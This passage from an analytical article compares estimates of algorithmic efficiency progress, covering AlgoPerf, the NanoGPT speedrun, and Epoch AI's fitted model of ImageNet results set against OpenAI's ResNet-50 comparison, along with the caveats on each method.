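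In the main category, each algorithm got five attempts with different settings, and the fastest successful attempt counted. The organisers repeated this five times and took the median. A second category allowed no outside tuning, so any search for good settings counted towards the algorithm's training time. In the final scoring, algorithms scored higher for coming close to the fastest time on more of the eight models.

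The winner of the main category, Distributed Shampoo, was 28% faster on average than a well-tuned baseline. In the second category, Schedule Free AdamW beat its baseline by 8%. Neither figure includes any gain on ResNet-50, because both winners and both baselines failed to reach 77.4% reliably. The averages count a failure as a success at the time limit, so all four have the same time for ResNet-50. The only entry to reach the target reliably was Generalized Adam, a family of well-established methods, and it used 97% of the 17.5 hours allowed.

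A newer round did no better at this target. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested 13 entries that had to use the same settings for every model, this time on four A100s. None trained ResNet-50 to 77.4% within the limit of nearly 21 hours. When the researchers allowed 10% more errors, lowering the target to about 75.2%, six succeeded. A version of Schedule Free AdamW took 11% of the time allowed, and the other five took 40% to 61%.

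No algorithm reached the original target, but when it was lowered by just over two points, Schedule Free AdamW led by a wide margin. Some of that lead may come from the learning rate. Schedule Free AdamW has no preset schedule for lowering it, whereas algorithms that follow one tend to gain much of their accuracy near the end of training. Fewer training steps also don't necessarily mean less training time. Muon, a recent algorithm that does extra matrix arithmetic before each adjustment, took 47% longer per step than the baseline on ResNet-50 in one implementation.

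The modest average gains in AlgoPerf are compatible with MosaicML's sevenfold gain, because AlgoPerf forbids smaller images, faster data loading and changes to the network, and its baselines were already well tuned. The averages do suggest that the algorithm for adjusting the weights accounts for only a small share of the savings possible with a whole recipe.

MLPerf, also run by MLCommons, no longer includes ResNet-50. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists version 4.1 as the last with the ImageNet test, which had a target of 75.9% top-1 accuracy. The results Nvidia published for version 6.0 in June 2026 cover language models, image generation and recommendation. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) names the same areas plus reinforcement learning for version 6.1, in November 2026.

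Even MLPerf's old ResNet-50 results would be a poor guide to algorithmic progress. The main division required every entrant to train the same model, and if a run needed fewer epochs than the reference program with the same settings, MLCommons adjusted its time as if it had needed the expected number. These rules make sense for comparing hardware, but they remove some of the gains that a measure of algorithmic efficiency should count.

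### A similar contest for language models

Contests of this kind have since moved to language models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, entrants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed prediction error on eight Nvidia H100s. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used AI tools to estimate each record's training compute and found that almost all of the saving in time came from using fewer FLOP, with everything else contributing a factor of only about 1.1. Other factors mattered much more in DAWNBench, probably because the speedrun began with fixed hardware and software that already used it well. Gundlach puts the gain in efficiency at about 1.6x a year, which halves the compute needed every 17 or 18 months. This is close to OpenAI's figures for image classifiers, but the agreement means little because the rate depends on the period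 chosen. Gundlach spreads a total gain of roughly 30x over the seven years since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, the model that the contest imitates. Spread over the two years of the contest itself, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year. Gundlach also warns that entrants have tuned their methods closely to this one test, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, does not expect some of the improvements to work on larger models.

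## The statistical estimate: Epoch AI's model of published results

OpenAI's comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy depends on one pair of networks. In a study for Epoch AI, released in 2022 and revised in 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a single equation to the results of 124 published image classifiers and calculated the rate of algorithmic progress from the equation's coefficients. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. The central estimate is shorter than OpenAI's 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and the recalculated 13 to 15 months at ResNet-50's, but the interval includes them all.

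### The equation

Erdil and Besiroglu treat top-1 accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the fitted coefficients, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

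Erdil and Besiroglu measure compute in multiples of AlexNet's, which they put at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP (counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations), and the number of images in multiples of ImageNet's 1.28 million. The full equation also has a random error term. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, close to the 63% they list.

The year terms represent algorithmic progress. A network from a later year gets a higher C from the same compute and a higher D from the same images. Because the equation multiplies the two curves, more compute cannot fully make up for too few images. A 2012 method trained only on ImageNet could not exceed 85.6%, the value of σ(D), however long it trained.

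The halving time follows from the two coefficients in C. Each year of progress adds 0.159, and halving the compute subtracts 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Progress therefore makes up for a halving of compute in

0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months

The published figure of 8.95 months is a bootstrap average. Erdil and Besiroglu repeatedly resampled their dataset and refitted the equation to each sample. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The year coefficient in D is too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all the measured progress comes from better use of compute.

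The interval is wide because the dataset is small and most of its networks come from the later years. Quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, and 2% to 5% of the resamples produced one of these alternatives. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that they assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to estimate a changing one. Their result is therefore not evidence that the rate was constant.

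### Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute

ResNet-50 had better methods and more compute than AlexNet. Because gains shrink as accuracy rises, the share of the improvement credited to each factor depends on which one is counted first. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

For example, suppose ResNet-50 is a 2015 network with seven times AlexNet's compute and the same images. In the fitted equation, three years of better algorithms add 8.1 points of accuracy at AlexNet's compute, but only 7.0 points at ResNet-50's. The average of the two is 7.5 points out of a total gain of 11.9, so 63% of the gain is attributed to algorithms.

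Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures for this step are 64.9% for algorithms and 35.1% for compute. (Their table lists the total improvement as 23.7 points, but its other rows imply about 13.8.) Algorithms account for a smaller share in later comparisons. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a far larger network trained on many more images, they account for 34.1% of the improvement, compute for 40.9% and data for 25.0%. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of the study, Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

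These shares divide up points of accuracy, so they don't translate directly into a saving in compute such as OpenAI's tenfold figure.

### Differences from OpenAI's method

| | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 16 networks at AlexNet's accuracy, 2 at ResNet-50's | 124 published models |
| What sets the rate | The lowest compute so far for a fixed accuracy | An equation fitted across all the papers |
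| Accuracy | Fixed top-5 target | Final top-1 accuracy |
| Training counted | Up to the first epoch that reaches the target | The whole run |
| Training images | ImageNet only | Larger collections allowed |
| Re-implementations | Used for most networks | Excluded |
| Networks from architecture search | Included | Excluded |

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks found by neural architecture search because they expected such networks to respond differently to extra compute. This excludes EfficientNet, the final network in both of OpenAI's comparisons. They also took at most three of the top models from each paper, so their data contain few of the small, low-compute models needed to find the minimum compute for 76% top-1 accuracy.

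Epoch AI's central estimate, a halving every 8.95 months, gives a 25-fold fall in compute over the 41.6 months between the ResNet and EfficientNet papers. The ends of the confidence interval give falls of about 3x and 3,400x, a range that includes both OpenAI's 10x and the recalculated 7x. Over the seven years of the AlexNet series, the central estimate gives a fall of about 670x, compared with OpenAI's 44x, and the interval runs from 10x to 13,000,000x.

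Erdil and Besiroglu describe their estimate as consistent with OpenAI's. It is, but the interval is so wide that it would be consistent with almost any plausible result. The central estimates are far apart, and they suggest an easy target and faster software as explanations.

### Does an easy target explain the gap?

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that OpenAI's method underestimates progress because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. They give it as 36.7% top-1, but that is AlexNet's error rate, and their appendix correctly gives an accuracy of about 63%. The appendix also shows how the halving time in their own model changes with the target:

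| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The halving time varies more than tenfold across the whole table, but only slightly between AlexNet's accuracy (56.5%) and ResNet-50's (76.1%). Calculated from the published coefficients, it falls from about 7.7 months to about 7.1 months over that range. This difference is far too small to explain the seven-month gap between the two studies.

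The steep drop at the highest accuracies comes from the form of the equation. For networks trained only on ImageNet, σ(D) caps accuracy at 85.6% in 2012 and 87.2% in 2019. Close to that cap, an older method needs an enormous amount of compute, so even a slight improvement in the use of data removes most of the compute needed. The 0.67 months at 88% is therefore a prediction about targets that older methods could barely reach or could not reach at all, rather than a trend observed in networks that reached that accuracy with less and less compute.

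### Do faster software libraries explain it?

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that OpenAI re-implemented old networks with modern software. Libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN run standard calculations much faster than they used to, so a modern version of AlexNet benefits from software progress that the comparison doesn't count.

This would be a good objection to a comparison of training times, but OpenAI counted operations, and a faster library leaves their number unchanged.

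Faster libraries could affect Epoch AI's own figures, however. When Erdil and Besiroglu could not count operations, they estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use, which they often assumed was 30%. If the true share rose from 20% to 40% as libraries improved, assuming 30% throughout would overstate the compute of early networks and understate that of later ones, making faster software look like a twofold algorithmic gain. The size of this effect depends on how many of the 124 estimates came from training time.

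Re-implementation can also reduce the measured gain by improving how the older network is trained. Hernandez and Brown believed that their version of AlexNet set its initial weights by a better method than the original, but they give no estimate of how much this helped. Better initial weights can reduce the number of epochs a network needs, and therefore its operations.

### How accuracy becomes compute

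The gap more likely comes from how each study treats accuracy above the target. OpenAI counts compute only until a network reaches the target, while Epoch AI counts the whole training run and uses the fitted equation to convert any extra accuracy into compute.

Comparing EfficientNet-b1, which Epoch AI's data exclude, with ResNet-50 can give a rate close to either study's, depending on whether b1's extra accuracy is credited. A full b1 training run uses 1.4 times less compute than ResNet-50's and reaches 79.1% top-1 accuracy, three points higher. According to the equation, a 2015 method would need about 12 times more compute to gain those three points. Multiplying the two factors makes b1 about 17 times more efficient than ResNet-50, which means the compute needed halved every ten months. Counting only the 71 epochs b1 needed to reach the target accuracy gives a 7-fold gain and a halving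 time of nearly 15 months.

The conversion depends on the compute coefficient of 0.154. If that coefficient is too low, the model overstates both the compute needed for extra accuracy and the rate of algorithmic progress. Tan and Le's enlarged ResNet-50 gives a rough check. It reached 78.8% accuracy with about four times the original's operations per image, while the equation predicts that such a gain would take about nine times as much compute. A coefficient of about 0.24 would match their result and, with the year coefficient unchanged, would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to about 13.

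That would remove most of the disagreement with OpenAI. But it comes from one network and one way of enlarging it, so it shows only that the result is sensitive to this coefficient.

### Unequal laboratories

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed estimates of this kind for language models in a February 2026 newsletter article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He distinguishes statistical models from what he calls the "lines on a graph" approach, which picks a level of performance and tracks the least compute needed to reach it. OpenAI's ResNet-50 comparison uses the "lines on a graph" approach with only two data points.

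Ho's main criticism of such lines is that a few points can give absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that direct comparisons of language models give widely varying gains at fixed compute, from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. The ResNet-50 comparison is less sensitive to error because its two networks are three and a half years apart. Even if the sevenfold fall were fourteenfold, the halving time would shorten only from 14.8 to 10.9 months.

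Statistical models use more data but depend on their assumptions. A language-model study led by Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms in any given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raised an objection that Ho takes seriously: some laboratories are ahead of others, and a laboratory may choose how much compute or data to use partly based on how good its algorithms are.

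The fit underestimates algorithmic progress if the laboratories with the best algorithms also train at the largest scale, because it attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to scale. If laboratories instead use good algorithms to train at a smaller scale, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill ran simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better algorithms went with larger training sets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5).

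Whitfill also compared the language-model study's coefficient for the effect of more data, about 0.04, with the value from experiments that held the algorithm fixed, about 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference means the study overstated progress about ninefold, but he calls this very much a first pass because the two values could differ for many other reasons.

The objection also applies to the ImageNet study, because its equation assigns the same algorithmic quality to every network from the same year. The factor of nine does not apply here, since it comes from language-model coefficients. The direction of any bias is also uncertain, though the check against Tan and Le's enlarged ResNet-50 suggests that the ImageNet study overstates progress, but by much less than ninefold.

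OpenAI's comparison avoids this problem because it takes each network's operations as given and doesn't have to estimate the value of extra compute from differences between laboratories.

### Gains that grow with scale

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation also implies that a year of better methods reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large training runs. Experiments on language models cast doubt on this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, and transformers, which largely replaced them, at a range of sizes. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

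Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, added other known improvements, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x. The largest training runs behind this estimate were several orders of magnitude smaller than those budgets. Two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the run accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows only a constant twofold improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer.

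The multipliers apply only to language models, but the problem may well exist in vision too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who found that a miniature vision transformer performed poorly with only the compute of a 1989 network. If newer vision networks benefit more from large amounts of compute, the nine-month figure is an average over many scales and may not hold at any particular one. OpenAI's comparison is easier to interpret because it fixes the starting network and the accuracy, but that also means its rate may not hold for other starting points.

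Ho also cautions that much of the measured progress in language models may come from better training data. This matters less for ImageNet, because OpenAI's networks all trained on the same images and Epoch AI's equation has a separate term for the number of images, though not for their quality.

### Replies to comments, and later use

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged several limits of their model in the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They assumed that compute and better algorithms can substitute for each other, but they could not test this with their data, so they advised against using the model for networks with unusual combinations of compute, data and methods. More than half of their networks used exactly the same training set, which left the effect of data very uncertain. They called ImageNet "a bad benchmark" for vision models and said they chose it because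 better benchmarks were too new to have results for older networks.

They added that some progress on ImageNet consists of fitting methods to that one test, and that this would probably count as algorithmic progress in their model. OpenAI's comparison has the same weakness, since researchers developed both ResNet-50 and EfficientNet with ImageNet results in mind.

One commenter objected that researchers discover better algorithms by running many experiments, so compute is a cause of algorithmic progress. If so, the nine-month rate may be useful for forecasting, but it can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to OpenAI's figures, which also leave out the compute spent on research.

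Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the ImageNet estimate. Its *AI software progress* page lists no new one among its items from August 2025 to September 2026. The old figure is still used, often as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 2.5, or a halving of the compute needed every nine months. It is the baseline rate in Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct approach interactive model*, and *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, also cites it.

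Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the nine-month figure as one of four estimates of efficiency progress, with a weight of one sixth. He asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In his model this requires, among other things, that each doubling of research effort more than double the efficiency with which AI systems use compute. His central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of effort. Replacing nine months with 14, the middle of the recalculated range for ResNet-50, would lower that to about 1.01. This change is small compared with his uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52, but it removes most of the margin above 1.
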